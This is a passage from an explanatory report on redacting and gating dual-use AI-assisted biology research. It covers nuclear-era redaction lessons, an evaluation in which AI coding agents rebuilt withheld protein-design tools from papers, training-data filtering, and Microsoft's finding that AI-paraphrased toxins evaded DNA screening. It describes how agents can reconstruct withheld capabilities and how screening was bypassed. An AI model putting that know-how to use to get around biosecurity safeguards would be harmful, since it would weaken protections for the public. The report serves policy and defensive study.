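Taking a file down limits its spread but doesn't remove copies people have already made. DW found that the Justice Department had removed more than 500,000 Epstein files from its website within about two weeks of the January release, but a public archive had already saved them. If the authors could not accept the three enzyme scores becoming public, they should keep the original spreadsheet out of the folder they are preparing for release, because one wrong upload would expose the scores.

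The colleague should also repeat the test on the journal's version when it appears, because typesetting creates new files and the journal may have used an editable figure from the authors' first submission.

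## Can withheld content be worked out from what remains?

Even if the laundry-enzyme paper passes every test and none of its files contains the three missing scores, a reader may still learn something about them, because its authors knew those scores when they wrote the rest of the paper. Suppose the discussion mentions that two of the 12 versions did worse than a commercial enzyme. If only one of the nine published scores is that low, one of the missing scores must be that low too.

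Clues from different places can combine. Suppose the authors also withhold the name of the natural enzyme they started from, and a public database lists 400 candidates. The text says that it works in cold water, which is true of one candidate in ten. The reference list is full of papers on fungi, the source of one in four, and a figure shows a size that fits one in five. If the clues are independent, the number left is:

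400 × 1/10 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 2

None of these details identifies the enzyme by itself, so a reviewer checking the paper sentence by sentence would probably approve them all. Clues rule out fewer candidates when they overlap. If nearly all the cold-water enzymes came from fungi, for instance, the references would rule out few additional candidates.

*The Problem of Redaction* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes the same difficulty in US nuclear documents. Reviewers have to decide whether a sentence gives away a secret, either alone or combined with another. Even a leftover preposition can show whether the missing word was singular or plural. The historian Peter Galison argues that classification treats knowledge as if it came in separate pieces, when each fact is connected to many others. Wellerstein thinks this applies more to science than to most subjects. It is hard to deduce how many of a certain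 bomb component a factory made, but the chemistry of plutonium follows from other chemistry and is the same in every country. Much of biology can be deduced in the same way, which is one reason the experts who met in Geneva in 2012 expected a knowledgeable scientist to fill the gaps in the H5N1 papers.

### Two copies of one document

The US government often keeps copies of a document at several agencies, and different people review them. Wellerstein asked the Department of Energy for the same 1970 memorandum twice, in 2008 and 2010. One reviewer released the upper of two passages and removed the lower, and the other did the reverse, so together the copies contained both passages in full. Chuck Hansen, who collected nuclear documents, used to staple together three or more versions of the same page. Wellerstein doesn't think such mismatches show carelessness, since two competent people can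 read the same rules differently.

An AI-assisted biology project can produce mismatched copies in the same way if different people edit its announcement, technical report and preprint. Checking every version against a single list of withheld items, as the laundry-enzyme authors did, would catch most of the mismatches. Some early nuclear officials left sensitive numbers out of a document from the start and kept them on a separate sheet in a safe.

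Comparing versions of a document can also expose an unmarked omission. In August 1945 the US Army released the Smyth Report, its official account of how scientists had built the atomic bomb. It included a sentence about an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford from working. The edition that Princeton University Press published the next month omitted this sentence without marking the gap. The Russian translation was based mainly on the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, noticed this in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had studied the report in great detail. The deletion did not keep the information secret, and it may have shown Soviet readers which sentence the Americans regretted publishing. A British edition and a later US government reprint still included the sentence.

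### The mark as a signpost

Readers don't need to compare texts to find a visible redaction. It shows where the secret is and roughly how long it is, and the surrounding text usually shows what it is about. Wellerstein calls this "rather generous" to anyone looking for secrets, and says that blacking something out is only a step away from highlighting it. The attention hazard therefore applies within a single paper, since one black bar in 60 pages shows an attacker which paragraph to work on.

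Authors can make a redaction less informative by replacing a whole section with a general note, as Anthropic did with its redacted appendix. This makes it harder for readers to tell which part of the section was sensitive, but it also removes harmless material that other scientists could have used.

Redaction marks can also mislead people about where the valuable information is. Unredacted's *annals of overclassification* (2014) describes a 1961 memorandum to President Kennedy on nuclear forces, from which Pentagon reviewers removed nearly 20 pages even though the government had already declassified and published it. Anyone who assumed those pages held valuable secrets would have wasted time trying to recover them. In a field where reviewers remove too much, the marks are less useful to attackers, but honest readers also lose a lot of information.

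People also easily overestimate what a careful reader can do with a clue. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel points out that the Soviet Union got the design of the Nagasaki bomb from two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, so it did not have to deduce it from published reports. *How not to redact a warhead* (Wellerstein, 2021) discusses a 1999 weapons report in which the outlines of warheads showed faintly through the redactions. Wellerstein knows of no case in which such a slip helped a country build a bomb, because building one takes so much other work.

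Nuclear weapons are a favourable case for secrecy because a country that deduces a missing fact still needs uranium or plutonium and the industry to produce it. If the withheld item is software, someone who works it out may have little left to do.

### What AI adds

Hansen spent years collecting and comparing documents. An AI agent can go through every version of a paper, its supplement, its references and the relevant databases in much less time. It can also suggest what the missing content might be. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) built a harmless test of this skill called AutoExperiment. Agents receive a machine-learning paper and its code with important functions missing, and have to write those functions and run the experiment.

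Developers sometimes keep the code and weights of a biological AI tool private to prevent misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, explains that this protection may fail if someone can recreate the tool from limited public information. The institute wanted to know whether AI coding agents could rebuild a tool whose developer has published only a description of it.

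*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports the test, which the institute ran with SecureBio. The researchers chose three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures. The third tool designs drug-like molecules, and its code and weights have never been public. *ReproBAIT* calls it CMD and withholds its name for commercial reasons. It also withholds the date of the paper describing CMD, because the date could help identify the tool.

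Four general models took part in the test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. A fifth, Claude Fable 5, refused the task. Each model made six attempts to rebuild each tool, three with only the abstract of the paper describing it and three with the full paper and any supplement, for 72 attempts in all. In every attempt, the agent had training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no internet access. Fidelity is the rebuilt tool's result on one measure as a percentage of the original tool's result. The table gives the range of the models' average fidelity scores.

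| Tool | What the rebuilt version had to do | Abstract only | Full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMD | Generate chemically valid molecules | 100.5–101.6% | 99.2–100.7% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Recover natural sequences from protein shapes | 67.9–101.0% | 76.7–109.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 (without GPT-5.6 Sol) | Generate protein structures that are likely to fold as intended | 0–19.6% | 0–22.8% | $31.24 |

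Claude Opus 5 did best on ProteinMPNN, reaching 112.5% in its strongest attempt. It was working towards that particular score, while the original developers had wider aims, so the result does not show that it built a better tool. The original training code is a fairer comparison, and it reached only 89% when Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran it for the same 12 hours.

All four models came close to the maximum score on CMD for producing valid molecules, meaning ones that obey the basic rules of chemistry. The test didn't measure whether any of the molecules would be useful as a drug, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Still, CMD is the only one of the three whose code was never public, and the agents matched this part of it for the price of a meal.

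No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning known protein structures, which Muthupandiyan and colleagues count as a failure. Two attempts by Claude Opus 5 scored close to 60%, but almost none of the structures contained the flat, folded sheets found in most natural proteins. These failures offer limited reassurance because the original training code scored zero under the same limits, so the time and computing power may have been too small for anyone to succeed.

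### Did the agents already know the answer?

Giving the agents the full paper instead of the abstract raised the average ProteinMPNN score from 84.5% to 92.2%. It made almost no difference for CMD, and the RFdiffusion3 scores varied too much to tell whether it helped. At first glance, these results suggest that a developer gains little by publishing an abstract and keeping the paper private.

But the agents may have had more to work from than the abstract. ProteinMPNN came out in 2022 and has been widely copied and discussed, so the paper or its code was probably in the models' training data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues had another AI model check the records of all 72 attempts for signs that an agent was recalling details it had not been given. It found clear signs in seven attempts and possible signs in another 17. Of those 24 attempts, 17 were on ProteinMPNN and only three on CMD. These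 counts are rough because the checking model was weaker than some of the models it was judging.

If memory explains much of the result, the test understates what withholding a paper can do. An agent that has only the abstract of a new tool cannot draw on four years of public discussion, so the gap between the two conditions could be much wider than 7.7 points. A test on tools newer than the models' training data would show whether it is.

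Muthupandiyan and colleagues also gave the agents the data, so that every attempt would start from the same place. That is reasonable for a comparison, but it makes the task easier than it would be for someone who had to find or produce the data. The researchers conclude that withholding code does not by itself guarantee control over what a tool can do, and they suggest more research on controlling data. That seems right for small tools. Withholding the weights has a similar limit, because an agent that can train its own version doesn't need the originals. Withholding them protects most when training took a great deal of computing power or data that nobody else has.

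In the abstract on the institute's website, Muthupandiyan and colleagues say that recreating tools could "invalidate" managed access. In the newer version of the paper, they use the more cautious "weaken", which better fits evidence from three tools and partial copies.

### Removing knowledge from a model

AI developers can also withhold information from the model itself by removing documents on dangerous subjects from its training text. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions about harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous biology.

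The filtered models did much worse on these questions and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted learning the missing material when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. However, a filtered model could use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt or let the model find it with a search tool.

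Filtering training data seems less durable in biological AI tools. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes tests called BioRiskEval in which a biological model could regain filtered knowledge, although its predictions remained too unreliable to be easily misused. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a family of protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Filtering weakened the models on the proteins it was meant to cover, left their other abilities largely intact, and worked better in larger models. But someone with the relevant data and modest computing power could overcome it by training the models further. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers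 have cited filtering as a reason they could safely release their weights.

A filtered model and a redacted paper fail for different reasons. An attacker has to supply the knowledge that the filtered model lacks, which takes data the attacker may not have. People and models reading a redacted paper already have a lot of knowledge, and the remaining text helps them use it to work out what was removed. They can also see that something is missing, whereas a filtered model may give a confident wrong answer that a novice cannot recognise as wrong.

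A filter is also easier to test than a redacted paper. Developers can train the model further, measure how much ability returns and record the cost of that training. Authors have no comparable measure, because the result depends on who is trying to work out the missing content. If one colleague tries and fails, someone else, or the same colleague on another day, might still succeed.

The two safeguards also depend on each other. A detail that no one publishes cannot get into the next model's training data. But even careful filtering by an AI developer does little about a protocol that is easy to find online, because a user can paste it into the filtered model's prompt.

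### What a redaction buys

Redaction is best seen as a way to make misusing a result slower and more expensive, and to reduce the number of people who can do it. The best-equipped groups lose the least time because they have the knowledge to work out what was withheld. Someone who could have followed the full instructions but cannot work out the missing step may be stopped altogether, at least until a better AI model is available.

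How long that takes depends partly on cost. If the cost of working out the missing part falls steadily, the delay is roughly:

delay ≈ h × log₂(C ÷ B)

Here C is the cost today, B is what the attacker can spend, and h is the time the cost takes to halve. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. A twentyfold fall in five years would mean the cost halved about every 14 months. If a withheld tool costs $100,000 to rebuild today and that cost falls at the same rate, an attacker with $10,000 would be delayed by just under four years. If the cost halved every six months, the delay would be 20 months.

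These figures cover only computing costs, and labour costs may be falling faster. Dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, which retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch. According to Righetti and colleagues, three graduate students at MIT took four months to build an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, whose code DeepMind withheld for six months. Labour costs also drop suddenly when a new AI model makes a task easy, so an author who has estimated a four-year delay should recheck it whenever a much better model appears. Righetti and colleagues warn that safeguards based on the assumption that "coding is hard" may not last long.

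Withholding data can make the delay much longer. AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that took decades of laboratory work to build. Righetti and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that it cost about $12 billion. Cheaper computers and better agents cannot replace measurements nobody has made. Righetti and colleagues think a shortage of data may be a strong barrier to harmful tools, but they are uncertain because some narrow tasks may need very little. The barrier can also disappear at once if another team publishes similar data.

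Withheld content is easier to work out when guesses are easy to check, and this matters more as guesses become easier to make. An agent rebuilding a protein-design tool can score each version on a computer and keep the best, which is why Muthupandiyan and colleagues emphasise the best attempt over the average. Guesses about a missing laboratory step still have to be tested in a laboratory, as with H5N1, so redaction should protect experimental details for longer than code and computer-generated designs. That difference will shrink if the better advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2026 models lets more novices do the testing.

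Whether the delay is long enough depends on how much time defenders need. If they can fix a screening program in six months, a redaction that lasts 20 months gives them ample time, provided someone tells them about the problem. If the only defence is a vaccine that will take ten years, the same redaction will fail more than eight years too early, and the authors will need to control access to the result more strictly or accept that it will eventually get out.

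## What can be done besides publishing everything or blacking it out?

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project is probably the best-documented case of staged disclosure in AI-assisted biology. Its researchers found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past DNA screening, and the screening companies had a first fix within two weeks. The team then spent most of two years working out what to publish, and offered managed access to the parts it held back.

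### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin's amino-acid sequence so that the protein kept its shape but screening software no longer recognised it. Such software mostly looks for sequences similar to known dangerous ones. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the rewriting to paraphrasing a sentence. Two DNA synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran thousands of rewritten versions of one toxin through their screening, and almost all passed.

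The team then had to decide whom to tell. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that at the workshop a White House biosecurity official held up the paper and told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute it. The team reasoned that it could tell anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment in a few hours, because they were already close to the problem. This was sensible, since telling them added little to what they could already do, and some of them could help with the fix.

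| When | Who learned of the weakness |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | The two companies, then a few trusted contacts, including US officials, and a small group at the workshop |
| The following months | Other developers of screening software and biosecurity specialists, in confidence |
| About July 2024 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations |
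| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint that left out many details |
| October 2025 | The public, through a fuller paper in *Science*, with some data and code available on request |

The first patch covered only the one toxin. To test whether the fix worked more widely, the team rewrote 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. It also gave the developers of four screening tools a chance to improve them. Before the patches, detection varied widely between tools and fell to zero in some cases, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Afterwards, the tools missed about 3% of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

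That 3% is hard to interpret. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed or caught variants would have been toxic. In the abstract, reproduced on Horvitz's project page, the team claims the improvement for variants "more likely to retain wild type–like function", meaning those most likely to work like the natural protein. The team judged this from predicted structures.

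Wittmann and Horvitz finished their first internal report on 27 October 2023, just over 23 months before the *Science* paper came out. Fixing the software took little of that time. Wittmann recalls in a Microsoft podcast that the team wrote the paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then took at least a year and a half to decide what to include. The five months between telling the consortium and posting the preprint gave companies time to install the patches. The ten months between the preprint and the paper gave much less protection, since attackers could already learn from the preprint that the weakness existed.

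The team spent part of the time arguing with its advisers and reviewers. Some of the experts it consulted wanted full disclosure, and others thought the details should never be published. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. The team resolved this by publishing more of the paper and restricting access to the rest. Co-author Tessa Alexanian says the team asked whether making each item public would change the risk at all, and restored a lot of information that was missing from the preprint.

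Alexanian describes three kinds of withheld material, in rising order of hazard: the rewritten sequences, the sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the code that produced the sequences. The record, like a table of successful protein designs, saves an attacker from having to do the testing.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds this material. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee at IBBIS decides whether to approve them. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Rejected applicants are given the reasons and can reply to them. The arrangement provides for declassification when the risk subsides and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run it indefinitely.

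This answers, at least on paper, the questions left unsettled when a journal withheld the botulinum sequence, and it provides the channel that officials failed to build for the H5N1 details. But Microsoft names no date or test for declassification, so a cautious committee could keep the material closed long after it stops being dangerous. IBBIS is also less independent than it may appear, since Alexanian is its technical lead and Microsoft pays for the programme. Regularly publishing the number of requests, approvals and refusals would help outsiders judge how the committee uses its power.

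### Where the comparison with software breaks

The team took its method from computer security, where researchers usually report a flaw privately to the program's maker. Many set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish after it even if there is no fix, so that the company can't ignore the report. A zero-day is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about, so they have had zero days to prepare. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the team organised itself like a computer emergency response team, a group that coordinates the response to such flaws.

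Microsoft concedes that the analogy "isn't perfect", because the team was looking for weaknesses before anyone had exploited them. That difference seems minor, since software researchers do the same. The analogy fit this case well mainly because the weakness was in software. A few developers maintained the screening tools and could change them quickly, and the team could test the new version on the same sequences.

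Most biological hazards have no equivalent of a software patch or vendor. If a paper described a way for a virus to escape existing immunity, nobody could update everyone's immune system. A researcher could tell a health ministry, a vaccine company or the World Health Organization, but none of them made the virus, and none would be responsible for producing a fix or announcing that it was ready. A 90-day deadline would therefore put pressure on nobody, and without a deadline or a fix, staged disclosure would mean withholding the result with no planned end.

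Attackers also probe software constantly, so every week of delay leaves people exposed. By contrast, James Diggans of Twist told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. If he is right, keeping the screening weakness quiet for some months added little risk, though it is also hard to say how much harm the patches prevented.

These patches may become outdated quickly. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the patched tools could still recognise the rewritten sequences after someone had cut them into short pieces. Two of the four tools did so reliably with pieces much shorter than the 200 DNA letters specified in a 2024 US screening framework, and newer versions of the other two improved. The tools were worse at detecting pieces that were less similar to the natural sequence.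 Wittmann and colleagues expect the existing screening software to become ineffective if AI tools learn to design working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones.

They don't think current design tools can do this, and they cite a laboratory study that tested the idea safely with harmless stand-in proteins. IBBIS also holds the data behind the new results. Diggans would like someone to repeat the original exercise every six months, which would make a single disclosure more like regular software updates.

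### Levels for pathogen data

IBBIS guards the results of one project. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose rules for a whole class of data. They also set out these rules in *Science* in February 2026. They want to control the data used to train biological AI tools before developers can get it. Their five biosecurity data levels (BDLs) sort data by what a model could learn from it. The names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

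| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities and hardware keys |
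| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the use, in a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants surpass known natural viruses in such traits, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening, in a trusted research environment with extra checks |

A trusted research environment is a secure computer system where researchers run their code on data they cannot take away. Only results that have passed a check can leave. England's OpenSAFELY already works this way with health records. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained in the environment would also stay inside. Other proposed safeguards include decoys, fake records that raise an alarm when someone opens them. Nobody has yet shown that such environments can handle large AI training runs, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect them to be expensive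 enough to need public money.

Under one proposal, scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee at their institution or in their region would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board, which Congress would have to create, would write the rules and handle the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government grantees. They would cover only new data because nobody can recall data from the open web, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

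Existing controls on patient data give some idea of how long honest users might wait. FITBIR, a US database for research on brain injuries, takes about 10 business days to decide on a request. For some of the genomic data on BioData Catalyst, a US platform for heart, lung and blood research, approval often takes two to six months. Either wait would be serious in a pandemic, and *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post, raises this question about the last pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". That should help once an outbreak is under way, but in the first days of a new disease, when a sequence is most urgently needed, people may not yet know that the pathogen qualifies.

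The evidence for controlling data is reasonable but early. Two large biological models trained without certain viral data did worse on tasks involving those viruses, and one improved when researchers trained it further on that kind of data. Restricting access to data also makes more sense than restricting access to code if agents can rebuild some tools from a paper, as the AI Security Institute's test suggests.

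However, the upper levels rest on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, because it can't learn enough from the sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If later models can learn the dangerous traits from data that is already public, the strictest controls will apply to the wrong data. A country that did not adopt the rules could also make them ineffective everywhere else by publishing the same kind of data.

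### Access on request

Most authors have no endowment or national board, and the simplest way for them to control access is to have people request the withheld material by email. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, published a database of 1,196 biological AI models released since September 2024 but removed the information about each model's safeguards. People with a "legitimate interest" can email to request it. Epoch doesn't explain the redaction, but a list of capable models with no safeguards would presumably make it easier for a malicious user to find one.

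This redaction probably protects very little. Epoch AI reports that only 1.4% of the models other than leading chatbots have any documented safeguards, so someone who assumed a given specialist model had none would nearly always be right. The missing entries also came from papers, most of them free to read, and Epoch describes how it used a language model to extract them. Someone could repeat the process, or read the paper on the model they cared about. The redaction does delay anyone who wants the whole list, since Epoch began with about 34,000 candidate papers and checked every reported safeguard by hand. But this delay may hinder policy researchers more than attackers, because researchers need the whole list and an attacker needs only one model.

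*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) is a set of 480 prompts for testing whether chatbots reveal dangerous biomedical information, so both the prompts and the answers can be hazardous. Its release policy makes the scoring rules, analysis code, overall results and cleaned-up descriptions of the scenarios public, but restricts the original high-risk prompts and the most detailed answers. Refusals and general answers can mostly be released after a routine check, answers with some technical detail may need redaction, and complete procedures are left out of the public release.

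Zhu and colleagues require anyone who wants the restricted material to state a research purpose, an intended use, an affiliation and a plan for keeping the data safe, and may give them only the part the work requires. Giving out the minimum is a good rule that the other designs could copy, because it limits what a leak exposes. But Zhu and colleagues don't say who would read the request, how long an answer would take or how to appeal, and their wording, that the material "may be provided", doesn't commit them to sharing it. Their ethics statement says that users must agree to terms before getting the data, but the appendix describes part of the release as unrestricted.

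| Design | Gatekeeper | Test for access | Cost to honest users | Likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase Project | Expert committee at IBBIS | Identity, affiliation, purpose and a signed agreement | An application, and limits on what they can share | Someone generates similar sequences with the same public tools |
| Biosecurity data levels (proposed) | Review committees and a Pathogen Data Board | Stricter at each level | Waiting, and working inside a restricted system | Models learn the same traits from open data, or other countries publish it |
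| Epoch AI's database | Epoch AI | "Legitimate interest", not defined | An email and an uncertain answer | Readers get the information from the original papers |
| BioDisclose | Not named | Purpose, use, affiliation and data-handling plan | Possibly partial access, with no stated deadline or appeal | Requests go unanswered, or similar requests get different answers |

Affiliation is the easiest thing for a gatekeeper to check, but relying on it tends to exclude the unknown scientists whose fresh perspective Racaniello valued in the H5N1 debate. IBBIS allows for this by accepting a good explanation from people without an institution. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls for transparent, defensible and consistently applied criteria. Epoch's test does not meet that standard because it is undefined.

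Small projects could share a system for controlling access instead of each building their own. CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access for its pandemic-preparedness platform that will protect dual-use information together with patient data, licensed data and companies' proprietary designs. One system for all of these is cheaper to run, but its operators should tell any scientist they turn away which reason applied. Alexanian says other groups with hazardous data are already talking to IBBIS about a similar process.

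### Sealing the missing part

A committee can decide who sees withheld material, but everyone else still has to trust that the authors have it and won't change it later. A sealed deposit reduces that need for trust. The authors put the withheld material in a file and compute its digital fingerprint with a standard algorithm such as SHA-256, which gives a 64-character code. They print the code in the paper and leave the file with an organisation that agrees to keep it closed. When the file is released, anyone can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the printed one. If they match, the file is the one the authors had when they published, because nobody has found a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

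The method could have helped in the dispute over Anthropic's ART discovery. If Mario Rodríguez Mestre's team had posted the fingerprint of a draft when it first noticed the repeats, it could now prove that the draft existed on that date, without having revealed anything.

A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the sealed claims are true, and other scientists cannot test them while the file stays closed. Authors could also cheat by sealing several contradictory files and opening only the one that turns out to be right. To prevent this, the paper should print a single fingerprint and describe in general terms what the file contains.

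The method has a more dangerous weakness when the withheld content is short or easy to guess. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file, but anyone can guess the content, compute the fingerprint of the guess and check for a match. Suppose the laundry-enzyme paper sealed only the name of its starting enzyme, which is one of 400 in a public database. A laptop could try all 400 in far less than a second. A sequence of 20 DNA letters has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible versions. A computer making 10 billion guesses a second could try them all in under two minutes.

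A plain fingerprint hides a longer sequence only if the sequence is unpredictable. A protein of 300 amino acids has far too many possible sequences to try. But if readers know that it differs from a published protein at one position, there are only 300 × 19, or 5,700, candidates. In such cases a plain fingerprint is worse than blacking the sequence out, because readers can use it to check which candidate is correct.

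The remedy is to add a long random number to the file before computing the code:

published fingerprint = H(random number + withheld content)

H is the fingerprint program, and the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. Someone who guesses the content correctly still cannot confirm it without also guessing the random number. A number of 256 binary digits has more possible values than any computer could try. The authors should keep the number secret and store it with the sealed file. If they lose it, they can no longer prove what they withheld, and if it leaks, a short secret is as easy to guess as it would be without the number.

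## Which rules apply, and who checks a redaction?

A fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a sealed file, but not that the authors had a good reason to seal it. Someone other than the authors has to read the withheld part to judge that, and very few rules require this. In the United States, the rules on dangerous biology mostly apply to federally funded research and work with physical organisms. A privately funded company that designs something on a computer and publishes the result can fall outside nearly all of them. Some AI laws cover redaction, but only in the safety documents that AI companies publish, not in their biology papers.

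### US policy on dual-use research

Congress has never passed a general law on biosafety. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance, in which only the Federal Select Agent Program has enforceable legal penalties. That programme applies to both private and public laboratories, but it regulates the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins, so a company that publishes a dangerous design without handling the organism has not broken its rules.

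The policies on dual-use research have been unsettled since 2024, when the US government combined its earlier ones into a single policy. NIH told its grantees that the new policy had one category for dual-use research of concern (DURC) and another for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and that it covered more agents than the earlier policies. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research that told officials to replace it within 120 days. That week, NIH issued an *Implementation Update* in which it withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 policy and stopped accepting proposals for dangerous gain-of-function research, which means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous.

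The replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government issued it on 20 July 2026, and it prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects that might fall into that category can get funding only after an independent body has reviewed them. Scientists first assess whether their own proposals might fall into it and state the answer in writing. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals for which the answer was no, and a deliberately false answer can lead to up to five years of ineligibility for federal life-science funds. The policy counts information hazards as harms, so scientists are supposed to consider what someone could learn from their results as well as what could escape from the laboratory.

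Much of this was not yet working by late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told grantees that any project already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements, and gave federal agencies 120 days to publish guidance. That period ended on 17 November. About a week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still showed the projects as paused. The government may not consider the guidance late, because another passage of the policy allows 180 days, until 16 January 2027.

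The policy largely exempts AI-assisted biology that stays on a computer. It applies when a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration instead chose to set up a group of officials to monitor developments in AI and biology.

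This boundary is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of harmless modelling projects from review. But a paper can make a design public long before anyone asks for money to build it, so the policy might apply too late to affect the decision to publish.

The other large gap is privately funded research. The policy applies to scientists and institutions that receive or apply for federal life-science funds. It only encourages others to set up equivalent oversight. In a footnote, the government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) described the same gap a year earlier. An AI company with its own laboratory and no federal life-science grants therefore has no duty under the policy to review its work or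 report on it.

The company might still have reasons to comply. An institution that ignores the advice may lose eligibility for future federal funding and contracts, which would matter to an AI company that hopes to sell to the government. The policy can also affect a company through its partners. A university that takes federal life-science money has to check all of its life-science research, including privately funded projects, against the definitions and report any potentially dangerous projects each year.

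The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University proposed that Congress extend dual-use oversight to computational research and the private sector. The argument is simple, since a design is just as dangerous when a company funds it, but the rule would be harder to write. A committee can look up the organism in a laboratory project, while a computational project may have only a model whose abilities nobody has measured. In Pappas's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, Allison Berke of RAND points out that scientists do not know how a model's training data translate into what it can design. She thinks US lawmakers are waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act.

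The July policy's provisions on publication are mostly advice. Journals "should consider" procedures for reviewing this kind of research, and editors could examine it more strictly than other papers. If a journal asks authors to declare such work, the authors must describe their precautions and any limits their funder placed on sharing information. These limits are the policy's strongest control over publication, because an agency could make a grant conditional on withholding a detail. But the policy has no rules on how to redact a paper, who may see the missing part or when to release it. The U.S. Government states in its official summary that it does not intend to impede researchers' ability to publish.

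A separate federal screening policy applies when someone tries to turn a published sequence into DNA. The White House released it on 5 November 2026, and it requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the sequence. Harvard Medical School lists NIH's deadlines as 13 July 2027 for DNA and 11 October 2027 for benchtop machines that make it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties apply to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to developers of design tools.

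Good screening would make publishing a sequence less risky, because fewer readers could get it made. But the policy's purchasing rule applies to people with federal grants, who are among the least likely to be planning an attack. A private buyer could still look for an uncertified supplier. According to Nextgov, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening mandatory.

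### Outside the United States

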